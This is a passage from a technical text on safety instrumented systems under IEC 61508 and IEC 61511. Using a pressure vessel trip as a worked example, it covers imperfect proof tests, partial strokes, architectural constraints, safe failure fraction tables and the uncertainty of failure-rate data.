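If the yearly test of the vessel's valve finds 90% of hidden failures and the valve stays in service for 15 years, the failures that the test can find contribute 0.0059 to the PFD and the other 10% contribute 0.0099. The original design, with one transmitter and one valve, then has a PFD of 0.017 instead of 0.0081, which puts it in SIL 1. More frequent tests would not bring the PFD down to the target, because the missed failures alone contribute almost twice the target.

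Incomplete tests also raise the PFD of redundant designs. With two transmitters, two valves and tests every six months, the trip had a PFD of 0.0005. If the valve tests find only 90% of failures, the PFD rises to 0.0016. The design still meets its target but is no longer in the SIL 3 range.

The 61508 Association estimates a valve's test coverage from the ways in which such valves fail, using OREDA, a reliability database for offshore equipment.

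| Failure mode | Share of failures | Method that finds it | In the proof test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to close | 32% | Closing the valve | Yes |
| Structural deficiency | 24% | Inspection and closing the valve | Yes |
| Other | 18% | Assumed visual inspection | Yes |
| Leaks when closed | 15% | Leak test | No |
| Closes too slowly | 11% | Timing the closure | Yes |

The coverage is 85% because the test includes everything except a leak test. This figure relies on an optimistic assumption about how many of the "other" failures visual inspection finds. If it found none of them, the coverage would be 67%.

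A test under unrealistic conditions can also mislead, as with ICI's high-temperature trip. At one Norwegian facility in the SINTEF study, ten valves on pipelines from the seabed would have passed a test at normal pressure but did not close at low pressure, when they would have been needed.

Imperfect tests substantially lower the risk reduction factor, even in a well-designed system. The association's worked example has three pressure transmitters and three input modules, each group voting 2oo3, followed by duplicated processors, duplicated output modules and two valves. With perfect yearly tests, its risk reduction factor is 777. Raising β for the groups that vote 2oo3, as the standard recommends, lowers the factor to 717. When the tests find 90% of the transmitters' hidden failures, 98% of the logic modules' and 85% of the valves', it falls to 295. The figures imply that the plant renews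 the equipment every ten years. All three results are in SIL 2, so a company that checked only the level would see no difference. But a company that needed a factor of 500 and relied on either of the first two results would have bought an inadequate trip.

### Partial strokes and staggered tests

In a partial stroke test, the valve partly closes and reopens while the plant keeps running. This shows that the valve is not stuck and starts to move in time, but not that it would close fully or seal tightly. Lundteigen points out in *TTK2 Design og analyse funksjonell sikkerhet*, a set of Norwegian lecture slides, that plants can run partial tests more often than full ones because the partial tests do not disturb production.

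The calculation splits the valve's failures according to the test that finds them. Suppose that a monthly partial stroke finds 60% of the hidden failures and a full yearly test finds the rest:

0.6 × λ × (1 month)/2 + 0.4 × λ × (1 year)/2 = 0.0003 + 0.0026 = 0.0030.

The trip's total falls from 0.0081 to 0.0045, so the original valve meets the target without a second one. This may well be the cheapest solution for the vessel, though a partial stroke that goes too far shuts the feed. Partial strokes only shorten the time that failures they can detect stay hidden. If the full test also misses 10% of the failures, the total over 15 years is 0.014.

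A safety function can also use both partial strokes and redundancy. Jin and Rausand's *Reliability of safety-instrumented systems subject to partial testing and common-cause failures* gives formulas for this combination. They allow a different β for each failure mode, which is useful where, for example, dirty air makes both valves stick but corrosion makes only one leak.

With two valves, technicians can also stagger the tests. Each valve still gets one test a year, but the tests are six months apart, so the valves never reach the end of their test intervals together. This reduces the average of the independent term by three eighths, from (λτ)²/3 to 5(λτ)²/24, which matters little because the term was already small.

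Staggering helps more with common cause failures. One of the valves is tested every six months, and a test of either can reveal a cause that has disabled both. This halves the common cause term, provided that a technician who finds one valve has failed checks the other immediately. The valves' PFD falls from 0.00070 to 0.00036, which is almost as low as if both valves were tested every six months, but takes half as many tests. Lundteigen and Rausand also note that staggering reduces the dependence that testing itself creates. A technician who works on both valves in one afternoon can leave both disabled in the same way.

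### Formulas, fault trees and Markov models

The simplified formulas suit functions like the vessel's, whose channels are identical, fail at constant rates, and are tested at the same time. Different methods suit other arrangements.

King could not use the formulas directly because his trip's channels crossed. One transmitter could close the valves through either of two sets of relays, while the other could use only one set. So he listed the trip's minimum cut sets, which are the smallest groups of parts whose joint failure would defeat it. He found 17, including the pair of valves, the pair of transmitters, and the logic solver by itself. He then calculated the probability of failure for each group and added the results. A fault tree identifies the same groups and helps when there are too many to find by inspection.

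In a Markov model, the system moves between states, such as both valves working, one failed and both failed, at specified rates. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, show that it leads to the standard's own formulas. For two independent valves, the first failure arrives at the rate 2λ and stays hidden for half an interval on average. The other valve fails in that time with probability λτ/2. If two failures fall at random in one interval, the later one comes two thirds of the way through on average, so both valves then stay dead for τ/3. The product is

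2λ × λτ/2 × τ/3 = (λτ)²/3,

which is the result of the integral.

Markov models are most useful when the order of events matters, as when a plant runs on one channel during a repair and shuts down if the other fails. But the number of states grows quickly with the number of parts. If the vessel's two transmitters, logic solver and two valves can each be working, failed but undetected, or failed and detected, the model has 243 states. Treating identical parts alike reduces these to 108. Constant repair rates also represent proof tests at fixed dates poorly, so an exact model has to run from one test to the next and then reset.

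If fault-tree software averages each part's PFD and then multiplies the averages, the result has the same error as squaring the average for the two valves. King corrects for this by multiplying by 4/3 for pairs and by larger factors for groups of three and four.

For the vessel, the choice of method hardly matters. Even the uncorrected multiplication would lower the calculated PFD of the design with two transmitters and two valves by only 1%, while the range of β in the Norwegian data changes it by a factor of four. Hauge and colleagues observe that researchers have put significant effort into modelling methods, yet very few sources have data on common cause failures. An engineer with a week for the calculation would probably do better to spend it on β and test coverage.

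### What an average hides

The original design's PFD averages 0.0081 but reaches 0.016 just before each test. It exceeds the target of 0.005 after less than four months, and for the last four and a half months of the year it is above 0.01, in the SIL 1 band.

This does not matter if demands are equally likely at any time. But if the control valve tends to jam in cold weather and technicians test the trip every spring, most demands would come late in the interval, when the trip is most likely to have failed. The accident frequency could then be nearly twice the calculated one. Moving the test to autumn would cost nothing, and most demands would then come soon after it, when the trip is least likely to have failed.

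A similar error arises when LOPA multiplies the average failure probabilities of separate layers of protection. If technicians test two layers on the same day each year, both failure probabilities peak together, and the product of the averages is too low by a quarter, as it was for two valves. Staggering the tests would help here too.

The average also does not show how high the risk is during a repair. A detected transmitter fault occurs about once in 250 years, so even a 30-day repair adds only 0.0003 to the PFD. During that repair, however, the vessel has no trip, and the expected number of deaths is 0.002 a year. A month with the feed running therefore uses up 16 years of the company's allowance of 0.00001 a year. The average can still meet the target because it spreads this risk over 250 years. Anyone near the vessel that month could reasonably object to the risk, so the owner should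 stop the feed or provide temporary protection even if the average is within the target.

The trip can deteriorate in the same way over the valve's life. If 10% of the valve's hidden failures escape every test, the original design's PFD rises from 0.008 in the first year to 0.026 in the fifteenth, so the average of 0.017 is not accurate for either year.

### Changes in the third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 addresses some of these weaknesses. Part 2, which covers hardware, adds requirements on diagnostic functions and an annex of requirements on common cause failures. IEC has scheduled the final vote on it to close on 13 November 2026.

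Part 6 remains guidance. The draft that IEC circulated in March 2025 adds methods for estimating β where redundant channels share a circuit board or a complex chip. It keeps the 2010 edition's shock model, in which damaging events occur at some rate and each channel has some probability of failing in each event. A power surge might then disable two of three transmitters, whereas the basic β model assumes that every common cause failure disables the whole group. The shock model needs more parameters than the basic β model, and the Norwegian study suggests that their values would be hard to find.

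A new annex to Part 6 gives three ways to include failures of the diagnostics themselves. Suppose a transmitter's self-test can stop working without anyone noticing, at an illustrative rate of 0.5 per million hours, and no proof test checks it for 15 years. On average, the self-test is then not working about 3% of the time. For the vessel's transmitter, this raises the PFD by only about 5%, because hidden failures were already 40% of the dangerous ones. But if a supplier claims 99% coverage, the same self-test failures would reduce the real coverage to about 96%, and the rate of hidden failures would be more than four times what the certificate implies.

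## Hardware fault tolerance and safe failure fraction

Suppose a supplier quotes 0.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours for the vessel's valve, when the true rate is 1.5. With yearly tests, the valve's calculated PFD is 0.0004, so a single valve appears to meet SIL 3. The arithmetic is correct but would not reveal that the rate is fifteen times too low. IEC 61508 therefore limits the SIL that designers may claim according to the design's redundancy, whatever its PFD. Engineers call these limits architectural constraints, and Lundteigen's 2026 course text compares them to "brake pads" on how far to trust the calculation.

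Wrong failure rates are only one reason to distrust the calculation. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, point out that the usual calculation covers only random hardware failures, leaves out software and reports an average over the test interval. An analyst may also misunderstand a device and overlook a way it can fail. Better models remove some of these weaknesses, but they still need failure rates that nobody knows exactly. The certification company exida also argues that, without a limit, somebody could claim that one set of equipment reduces a risk by seven orders of magnitude.

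The constraints apply separately to the sensors, the logic solver and the final elements, and the weakest of the three limits the SIL of the whole function. The function must also meet the PFD requirement. In *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, Lundteigen and Rausand rate a function as SIL 2 if its PFD is in the SIL 3 range but its architecture is good enough only for SIL 2.

### Fault tolerance, safe failures and device types

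Hardware fault tolerance (HFT) is the number of dangerous faults a group of devices can have and still do its job. If any k of n channels are enough to trip the plant, the HFT is n − k. A single valve has an HFT of 0, two valves voting 1oo2 have an HFT of 1, and so do three transmitters voting 2oo3. Three valves in series on one pipe have an HFT of 2, because any of them can stop the flow and so they vote 1oo3. HFT does not depend on failure rates or on β, the share of failures that disable both channels of a pair at once.

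The HFT that a design needs depends on the safe failure fraction (SFF) of its devices:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU).

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, and λ_DD and λ_DU are again the rates of detected and hidden dangerous failures. The SFF is the probability that a failure is either safe or detected. It does not measure how often the device fails.

The required HFT also depends on how well engineers understand the device. A device is type A if its failure modes are well defined, its behaviour after a fault is completely predictable, and enough field data exist to support its claimed rates of dangerous failure. Any other device is type B. According to Lundteigen's course text, valves, switches and other devices without programmed logic are generally type A, while logic solvers and "smart" sensors with their own processors are usually type B. A sensor that sends a plain analogue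 current and has a long record in service may count as type A. Two engineers could therefore classify the same pressure transmitter differently if they disagree about how well it is understood.

### The two tables

The tables below give the highest safety integrity level that IEC 61508-2 allows for a group of identical devices. The first table is for type A devices.

| SFF | HFT 0 | HFT 1 | HFT 2 |
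|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Type B devices have stricter limits.

| SFF | HFT 0 | HFT 1 | HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
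| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

The second table is the first moved down a row, so a complex device needs an SFF in the next higher band to get the same SIL limit as a simple one. PR electronics, a maker of signal electronics, prints both as a single table on its wall poster, and the layout suggests that this is why.

Looking up the vessel's parts requires their safe failure rates. The figures below are illustrative and are given per million hours. The dangerous failure rates of the transmitter and the valve are the same as those used earlier.

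| Part | Type | Safe | Dangerous, detected | Dangerous, hidden | SFF | Highest level for one device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | B | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 80% | SIL 1 |
| Logic solver | B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 97.5% | SIL 2 |
| Shutdown valve | A | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 50% | SIL 1 |

The original trip, with one transmitter and one valve, is eligible only for SIL 1, although its PFD of 0.0081 is in the SIL 2 range. Adding a second valve gives the valves an HFT of 1 and raises their limit to SIL 2. That design has a PFD of 0.0022, which meets the target of 0.005, but its single transmitter still limits the trip to SIL 1. The owner has to add a second transmitter or justify classifying the existing one as type A. With two transmitters and two valves, every part of the trip is eligible for SIL 2.

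Testing this last design every six months lowered its PFD to 0.0005, within the SIL 3 range, but the tables still limit it to SIL 2. To claim SIL 3, the owner would need a second logic solver, a third valve and a third transmitter, with any one of the three transmitters able to trip the plant.

The third valve is an expensive way to meet the table's requirement. In the table, each extra channel that can trip the plant by itself raises the SIL limit by one level, which corresponds to a factor of ten in PFD. On the vessel, the second valve lowers the PFD by nearly that much, but a third hardly lowers it further because of common cause failures.

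### Groups of unlike devices

When the devices in a group differ, the tables do not apply directly, so designers follow two merging rules. A channel with several devices in series gets the lowest level allowed for any one of them alone. A group of parallel channels gets the level of its highest-rated channel plus the group's HFT.

Lundteigen's course text gives an example of a group of three channels, all with type B devices, in which any one channel can perform the safety function. On their own, two of the channels would be limited to SIL 1 and the third to SIL 2. The group has an HFT of 2, so its limit is SIL 4. Removing one of the weaker channels lowers the limit to SIL 3, and removing the best one lowers it to SIL 2.

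Suppose the vessel has a simple pressure switch with an SFF of 70% as well as the smart transmitter. The switch is type A, and a designer could claim SIL 2 for it alone and therefore SIL 3 for the pair. Two identical switches would also get SIL 3, so the rule allows no higher claim for different devices, even though they are less likely to share a fault.

### More false trips, higher level

The valve's SFF of 50% limits it to SIL 1 when used alone. Suppose the designers fit a cheaper coil that burns out more often. Every burnt-out coil closes the valve, which is a safe failure, and the rate of safe failures doubles from 1.5 to 3.0 per million hours. The SFF is now

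3.0 / (3.0 + 1.5) = 67%,

and the table lets a single valve claim SIL 2. The valve is no more likely to close on demand than before. Its PFD is still 0.0066, and it now shuts the feed without cause about once in 38 years instead of once in 76.

A better valve can do worse in the same table.

| Valve | Safe | Dangerous, hidden | SFF | Highest level for one valve | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | SIL 1 | 0.0066 |
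| With the cheaper coil | 3.0 | 1.5 | 67% | SIL 2 | 0.0066 |
| A fifth as many failures of both kinds | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | SIL 1 | 0.0013 |

With the last valve, the trip's total PFD would be 0.0028, which meets the target. The constraint does not allow this valve to be used alone at SIL 2, but it does allow the valve with the bad coil, which gives the trip a higher PFD of 0.0081.

The PFD requirement would still reject the valve with the bad coil, so the anomaly does not by itself allow an inadequate trip to pass. But IEC meant the constraint to require a second valve in case the failure rates are wrong, and a designer can avoid adding one by making the first valve less reliable.

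One advantage of using a ratio is that it does not change when a supplier understates all the failure rates by the same factor. In the example that opened this section, dividing all the valve's failure rates by fifteen lowers the calculated PFD by the same factor, but the SFF stays at 50% and the table still limits the valve to SIL 1. The SFF limit protects much less against optimistic classification of failures. If the supplier declares one in five of the original valve's dangerous failures to be safe, the SFF rises to exactly 60%, and the table allows SIL 2 for a single valve.

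### Which failures count

The first edition of IEC 61508 made the anomaly worse by counting any failure that was not dangerous as safe. Lundteigen and Rausand noted in 2006 that a manufacturer could raise the SFF by adding features that had nothing to do with safety, and they doubted that IEC had intended this. If the vessel's valve had a position lamp that failed 0.8 times per million hours, those failures would have raised the SFF from 50% to 61% and the limit from SIL 1 to SIL 2. PDS, a Norwegian method for calculating reliability, already left such failures out.

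The 2010 edition closed this loophole. Failures with no effect on the safety function no longer count, and a safe failure counts only if it takes the equipment to its safe state. Certificates from before and after the change may therefore show different SFFs for the same device. exida's *Analysis of Architectural Constraints Applied to an ERC Assembly*, a paper on a coupling that disconnects in an emergency, emphasizes the difference between the two methods.

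In an example from the chip maker Analog Devices, *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs* (Borres, 2026) analyses a voltage regulator that powers the controller of a single-channel safety function. Per billion hours, the regulator has 2.2 safe failures, 1.66 detected dangerous failures, 1.77 hidden dangerous failures and 1.91 failures with no effect. Its SFF is 69%. Counting the failures with no effect would raise it to 77%, still below the 90% that the function needs for SIL 2.

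Borres then replaces the circuit's overvoltage protection with a monitor that detects voltages both too high and too low. The standard allows a claim of up to 99% diagnostic coverage for such a monitor, compared with 60% for the old protection. The SFF rises to 99.3%, and hidden dangerous failures fall from 1.77 to 0.04 per billion hours. This rise in SFF reflects a real improvement, but the number alone does not distinguish it from the valve's earlier rise, which came from a cheaper coil and involved no improvement.

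In 2006, Lundteigen and Rausand suggested replacing the SFF with a diagnostic failure fraction, the detected dangerous failures divided by all failures. For the vessel's transmitter, it would be 0.45/1.5, or 30%. Doubling the transmitter's safe failures would lower it to 20%, so a designer couldn't raise the fraction by adding failures that cause false trips. However, IEC would have had to recalibrate the tables, and a valve without self-tests would have a fraction of zero no matter how reliable it was.

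Partial stroke tests raise a different difficulty. The monthly test described earlier finds 60% of the valve's hidden failures and allowed a single valve to meet the PFD target, with a total of 0.0045 for the trip. If the test counts as a diagnostic, the failures it finds move from hidden to detected, the valve's SFF becomes

(1.5 + 0.9) / 3.0 = 80%,

and the single valve may claim SIL 2. If it counts as a proof test, the SFF stays at 50% and the owner must buy a second valve. Other writers had proposed partial strokes as a way to raise the SFF, and Lundteigen and Rausand objected that the standards did not say clearly what separated the two kinds of test. It might be automation, or running while the plant operates, or how often the test takes place.

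Lundteigen's course text gives a stricter rule for the current edition. A detected dangerous failure gets credit only if it leads to the safe state or people resolve it quickly relative to the time available to deal with a hazardous event. A fault that can go unnoticed for a month hardly meets that condition on a vessel where the pressure reaches its limit in minutes or less, so a cautious owner would treat the monthly stroke as a proof test.

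### The case for a crude floor

In *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2009) used examples from offshore oil and gas to examine whether the constraints had their intended effect. They concluded that a minimum HFT may be needed to compensate for systematic failures, but they objected to IEC 61508's use of the SFF to set that minimum and called the SFF "an unnecessary concept".

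Requiring minimum redundancy is easy to justify as protection against wrong failure rates. Suppose the designers buy the better valve, with 0.3 hidden failures per million hours, but dirty gas at this plant makes the true rate 3.0. With one valve, the trip's PFD is 0.015, three times the target, instead of the calculated 0.0028. With two valves and a β of 10%, the true PFD is 0.0030, so the trip still meets its target even though the designers did not foresee the dirty gas and assumed a failure rate ten times too low.

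This protection is much less certain for systematic failures, the kind the 2009 paper addressed. If a technician blocks the air vent on one valve, the other can still close the feed. But two logic solvers with the same faulty noise filter would both discard the high readings, and two valves of the wrong type would both stay open. Lundteigen (2009) also argued in her doctoral defence, *Safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, that added redundancy may not have the intended effect. The tables require a number of channels regardless of whether those channels could share an error. A second device of a different make would protect better against unforeseen errors, but it would require more spare parts and training.

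Lundteigen and Rausand ask on what basis IEC linked the SFF, the HFT and the level in the tables, and whether such rules could give false comfort. They still find the constraints useful for preserving good practice. In their 2006 paper, they compared the constraints to the precautionary principle, under which engineers add protection when they lack evidence that a design is safe enough. They also saw no clear evidence that the constraints captured complexity better than a calculation did.

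The defence is persuasive for a minimum HFT, which a plant can check by counting valves. The vessel example shows that this minimum tolerates a large error in the data. The defence is much less persuasive for the SFF, which is calculated from the same uncertain failure rates as the PFD, plus the rate of safe failures. Basing the required redundancy on the SIL alone would make the requirement harder to manipulate, but designers would lose the credit that Route 1H gives for good diagnostics.

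### Route 2H and the simpler table

IEC moved partly in this direction in 2010. According to exida's *What Architectural Constraints Does My Device Meet, and What Does it Mean?* (2016), the second edition kept the constraints from 2000 as Route 1H and added an alternative, Route 2H, for devices with well-supported failure data. Route 2H uses neither the SFF nor the two tables above. Its minimum HFT depends only on the required SIL and, at SIL 2, on how often demands occur.

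In return, the designer must take failure rates from service records of similar devices in similar conditions and calculate the PFD at 90% confidence, using rates high enough to allow for the uncertainty in the data. The standard does not specify how much experience is enough. Lundteigen's course text cites exida's suggestion of 30 million operating hours in at least ten different applications. A manufacturer with 1,000 devices in service would need 3.4 years to collect that many hours, and would depend on its customers to record every failure properly. A change to the hardware or software could make the old records invalid.

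For a SIL 2 trip with rare demands, Route 2H permits a single transmitter, a single logic solver and a single valve. The course text compares the two routes for a pressure trip much like the vessel's. Under Route 1H, the valve passes with an SFF of 62% and the logic solver with 95%, but the transmitter, at 85%, needs a duplicate that Route 2H does not require. However, cautious failure rates raise the calculated PFD, so the designers may still have to add the second transmitter or test more often to meet the SIL 2 limit.

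The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, used the SFF for programmable logic solvers but ignored it for sensors, valves and logic without software. Lundteigen and Rausand observed that this edition required more redundancy than IEC 61508 in most cases, unless the owner met certain conditions that reduced the required HFT by one. The second edition, in 2016, adopted a single table without the SFF, which PR electronics shows as identical to the Route 2H table.

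| Required level | Minimum HFT for sensors and valves, IEC 61511 (2003) | Minimum HFT, Route 2H (2010) and IEC 61511 (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SIL 2, low demand | 1 | 0 |
| SIL 2, high demand or continuous | 1 | 1 |
| SIL 3 | 2 | 1 |
| SIL 4 | Follow IEC 61508 | 2 |

For low-demand trips, the new table allows every owner roughly the reduction in required redundancy that the old edition allowed only under certain conditions. This appears to relax the standard, and it leaves no minimum redundancy at SIL 2. A single valve can again pass on an optimistic failure rate, so the data requirements themselves have to protect against bad data. Iddir (2015), writing shortly before the second edition, attributed the standard's redundancy rules to doubts about the reliability data used in PFD calculations. Those doubts apply as much to a SIL 2 trip as to a SIL 3 trip, although an error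 at SIL 3 would usually expose people to a greater risk.

Under the 2016 table, the cheapest design is acceptable again for the vessel. This design has one transmitter, one logic solver and one valve with a monthly partial stroke, and its PFD is 0.0045. It no longer matters whether the stroke is a diagnostic or a proof test. The owner must still justify the valve's rate of 1.5 failures per million hours, because the trip's PFD would exceed its target if the true rate were 20% higher. At SIL 3, the table requires two valves, two transmitters and two logic solvers.

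IEC has kept the SFF in its general standard. IEC's February 2025 draft of the third edition of Part 2 still contains separate tables for type A and type B devices and a mandatory annex on calculating diagnostic coverage and the SFF. The SFF does not appear in the draft's list of significant changes. Manufacturers who certify transmitters and logic solvers to the draft's rules would therefore still calculate an SFF, while many of the plants that buy the devices can choose their redundancy without it. The draft also adds an annex on common cause failures, which should at least make designers examine whether a second channel is independent of the first.

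## Where failure rates come from and how uncertain they are

The vessel's cheapest design meets its target only if the valve's true rate is close to 1.5 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. That is one failure in 76 years, so nobody can learn the rate by watching one valve. The second edition of IEC 61511 requires reliability data to be credible, traceable, documented and justified. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) explains that the data must also come from field experience with similar devices in similar conditions.

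### Field records

Since the 1980s, oil companies have pooled their maintenance records in OREDA, the offshore database. According to exida, the Norwegian company DNV runs it and SINTEF has analysed much of the data. SINTEF also publishes its own handbooks, named after the PDS calculation method. The 2021 edition draws mainly on 54 Norwegian facilities, most of them offshore, and covers more than 3 billion operating hours for equipment above the sea.

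Equipment experts and plant staff reviewed about 30,000 maintenance notifications and work orders for that edition. They decided whether each failure was dangerous, safe or neither, and whether diagnostics had detected it. The rate of hidden dangerous failures is their number divided by the total operating time. The Norwegian average for pressure transmitters is 0.48 per million hours, so the vessel's illustrative transmitter, at 0.3, is better than average.

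A failure's classification depends on how the plant uses the equipment. Losing hydraulic pressure disables a valve that needs the pressure to close, but only causes a spurious trip if a spring closes the valve. Estimated failure rates also depend on which failures people record. Ottermo and colleagues warn that figures from the Norwegian regulator's risk project mainly cover failures found in functional tests. These figures may be too low for valves and fire doors, where people also notice failures between tests.

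### Predictions and certificates

A manufacturer needs a failure rate before its device has any service history, so it usually predicts the rate part by part. The method is called failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), and exida says its engineers developed it in the 1990s. An analyst lists the device's parts and the ways each can fail, and takes a rate for each from a component database. The analyst then works out how each failure would affect the device and whether the self-tests would detect it.

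In the vessel's valve, for example, a coil might burn out 0.6 times per million hours and a spring might break 0.05 times. The burnt-out coil counts as a safe failure, while the broken spring counts as a dangerous and hidden one because it leaves the valve open. The figure for the valve is the sum of the rates of all its hidden dangerous failures.

The rates on a certificate can come from such an analysis, from laboratory tests or sometimes from field experience, so a buyer needs the report behind the certificate to interpret them. Even the Norwegian handbook relies partly on certificates and expert judgement for logic solvers, because there was little operational data on them.

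A site can also estimate failure rates from its own records. For the British trip described earlier, King calculated the PFD with the site's "preferred" failure rates. Such rates may fit local conditions better than those in any database, but a single site usually has few failures to count.

### Why predictions tend to be lower

Ottermo and colleagues often find that manufacturers' failure rates differ from operating experience. They explain that predictions tend to leave out systematic failures from installation, commissioning and operation. A prediction may assume clean gas and a correctly fitted valve, whereas field records include failures caused by dirt in the valve or a technician's mistake with its air line. Rates also depend on which parts count as the equipment. SINTEF counts the isolation valves and process connections as part of a level transmitter, so a plugged connection adds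 to the transmitter's field rate but not to a prediction for the instrument alone.

If half of the valve's 1.5 failures per million hours came from dirt and maintenance errors, a perfect prediction for the valve itself would be 0.75. IEC 61508 leaves systematic failures out of the calculation. The field rate is more useful for estimating the accident frequency, because the pressure in the vessel will rise just as far whether the valve sticks from age or from a technician's mistake.

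For some equipment, a predicted failure rate can reasonably be lower than OREDA's. exida's *OREDA Data vs. FMEDA Data* explains why OREDA's rate for solenoid valves was higher than exida's prediction for one manufacturer's model. OREDA's figure covers the whole category, including older and weaker designs, so a good modern model should have a lower rate. However, *Understanding the Similarities and Difference of Oreda and Fmeda Data Analysis* identifies the actions of the plants that use the equipment as the largest source of difference, and a better valve design would not remove that part.

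exida has published several comparisons. exida's *Comparing FMEDA Predicted Failure Rates to OREDA* calls the two kinds of result for sensors and valves "generally quite similar" when appropriately compared. In exida's *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data Part 5*, the company compares predictions for 35 transmitter designs with field data from OREDA and from Dow, a chemical company. The predictions alone vary considerably, because some cheaper designs lack protective components. A single average for "a pressure transmitter" could therefore be wrong for a particular model in either direction.

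exida's *Statistical Verification of FMEDA Predicted Failure Rates* compares the prediction for one model of gate valve with OREDA's records of 60 such valves under the same conditions. It reports that the field data statistically verify the prediction, using a 70% confidence interval. This is a demanding test if the valves had many failures and an easy one if they had few. It also concerns the total failure rate. A prediction could have the right total and still put too many failures in the safe category, which would make the PFD too low. exida sells predictions and certificates, so a comparison by someone else would be stronger evidence.

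Manufacturers' records of returned devices provide another check on predicted failure rates. exida's *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data Part 4* says that about twice a year a prediction is near or below the lowest rate consistent with those returns. exida investigates these cases and has found failure modes it did not know about. This check can reveal a bad component rate, but it is likely to miss problems that plants fix on site, such as plugged connections, which give them no reason to return the transmitter.

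Older field data can also be too optimistic for new equipment. SINTEF's 2013 handbook listed a rate of 1.0 hidden dangerous failures per million hours for level transmitters, but the 2021 edition lists 1.9. An engineer using the 2013 rate would calculate a PFD about half as high as with the 2021 rate for the same transmitter.

### Level transmitters at nine facilities

The newer figure comes from 57 failures among 542 transmitters at nine facilities. Ottermo and colleagues also give separate rates for transmitters whose measuring principle they knew, about 40% of those in the operating data.

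| Type of level transmitter | Hidden dangerous failures | Million hours | Rate per million hours | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacer | 3 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.9 |
| Free space radar | 6 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 to 5.4 |
| Differential pressure | 22 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 2.2 to 4.6 |
| Nuclear | 4 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 to 9.4 |
| All, including unknown types | 57 | 30 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.4 |

Displacers, which measure level through the buoyancy of a submerged body, seem the most reliable. Ottermo and colleagues point out that plants often use them in simple storage tanks, without foam or layers of different liquids. Their low failure rate might therefore not hold in a difficult separator.

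The low rate also depends on how the analysts counted. They excluded seven displacer failures at one facility because the failures shared a cause or were repeats. Including them would raise the total from three to ten and the rate from 0.7 to 2.4, close to the rate for radar. Excluding them is reasonable if the calculation covers shared causes separately, through β, but the facility still had seven more failures than the table shows.

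Failure rates at the nine facilities ranged from 1.1 to 7.2 per million hours. The highest is based on only two failures, but if all nine facilities had the same true rate, differences this large would occur by chance perhaps one time in a hundred. The interval of 1.5 to 2.4 therefore describes the average across these facilities, not the likely range for a tenth, where the liquid and maintenance may be different.

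The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate over time. A thousand valves watched for one year and a hundred watched for ten both provide a thousand valve-years, but only the second group would show much ageing. Suppose the rate for the vessel's valve rises steadily from zero when new to 3.0 per million hours after 15 years. The average is still 1.5, but towards the end the valve's PFD with yearly tests is about 0.013, twice the calculated value. Early failures cause the opposite error. Counting installation faults that plants have since corrected makes the long-term rate look too high.

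### What a few failures can prove

Suppose a supplier has recorded two hidden failures in two million hours of operation. The best estimate is one per million hours, but a worse device could have had only two failures by luck. If m is the expected number of failures, the probability of seeing no more than two is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2).

If m is the number of failures expected in two million hours, the probability of seeing two or fewer falls to 30% when m is 3.6. Dividing 3.6 by two million hours gives an upper limit of 1.8 failures per million hours at 70% confidence. For 90% confidence, the probability has to fall to 10%, which makes m 5.3 and the limit 2.7 failures per million hours.

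The same calculation gives the following limits for other records.

| Failures | Million hours | Best estimate per million hours | Upper limit, 70% confidence | Upper limit, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.14 |

IEC 61508 and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 specify at least 70% confidence in failure rates, but Route 2H, the option that does not use the safe failure fraction, requires 90%. The handbook's 70% upper confidence limit on the failure rate of pressure transmitters is only 8% above its best estimate because its data cover so many transmitters.

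The choice matters more for the vessel's valve. If its rate of 1.5 per million hours comes from three failures in two million hours, the upper limit is 2.4 at 70% confidence and 3.3 at 90%. At 2.4, the design with one valve and a monthly partial stroke has a PFD of 0.0062, which exceeds the target of 0.005. The design with one transmitter and two valves meets the target even at 3.3, with a PFD of 0.0032.

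These limits account only for chance. They do not cover unrecorded failures, or a plant with dirtier gas than the sampled plants. IEC's March 2025 draft of Part 6 adds an annex on estimating failure rates from field experience, with confidence limits and separate methods for detected and hidden failures. The annex should help engineers calculate these rates, but they will still have to judge whether the records suit their plant.

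### A valve that fails three times as often

Suppose the valve's true failure rate is 4.5 per million hours instead of 1.5, and the other assumptions are correct. The technicians test everything yearly unless the table lists a different interval.

| Design | Calculated PFD, valve rate 1.5 | True PFD, valve rate 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One transmitter, one valve | 0.0081 | 0.021 |
| The same, with a monthly partial stroke | 0.0045 | 0.0104 |
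| One transmitter, one valve, tested every six months | 0.0041 | 0.0106 |
| One transmitter, two valves | 0.0022 | 0.0039 |
| Two transmitters, two valves | 0.0011 | 0.0027 |
| The same, tested every six months | 0.0005 | 0.0013 |

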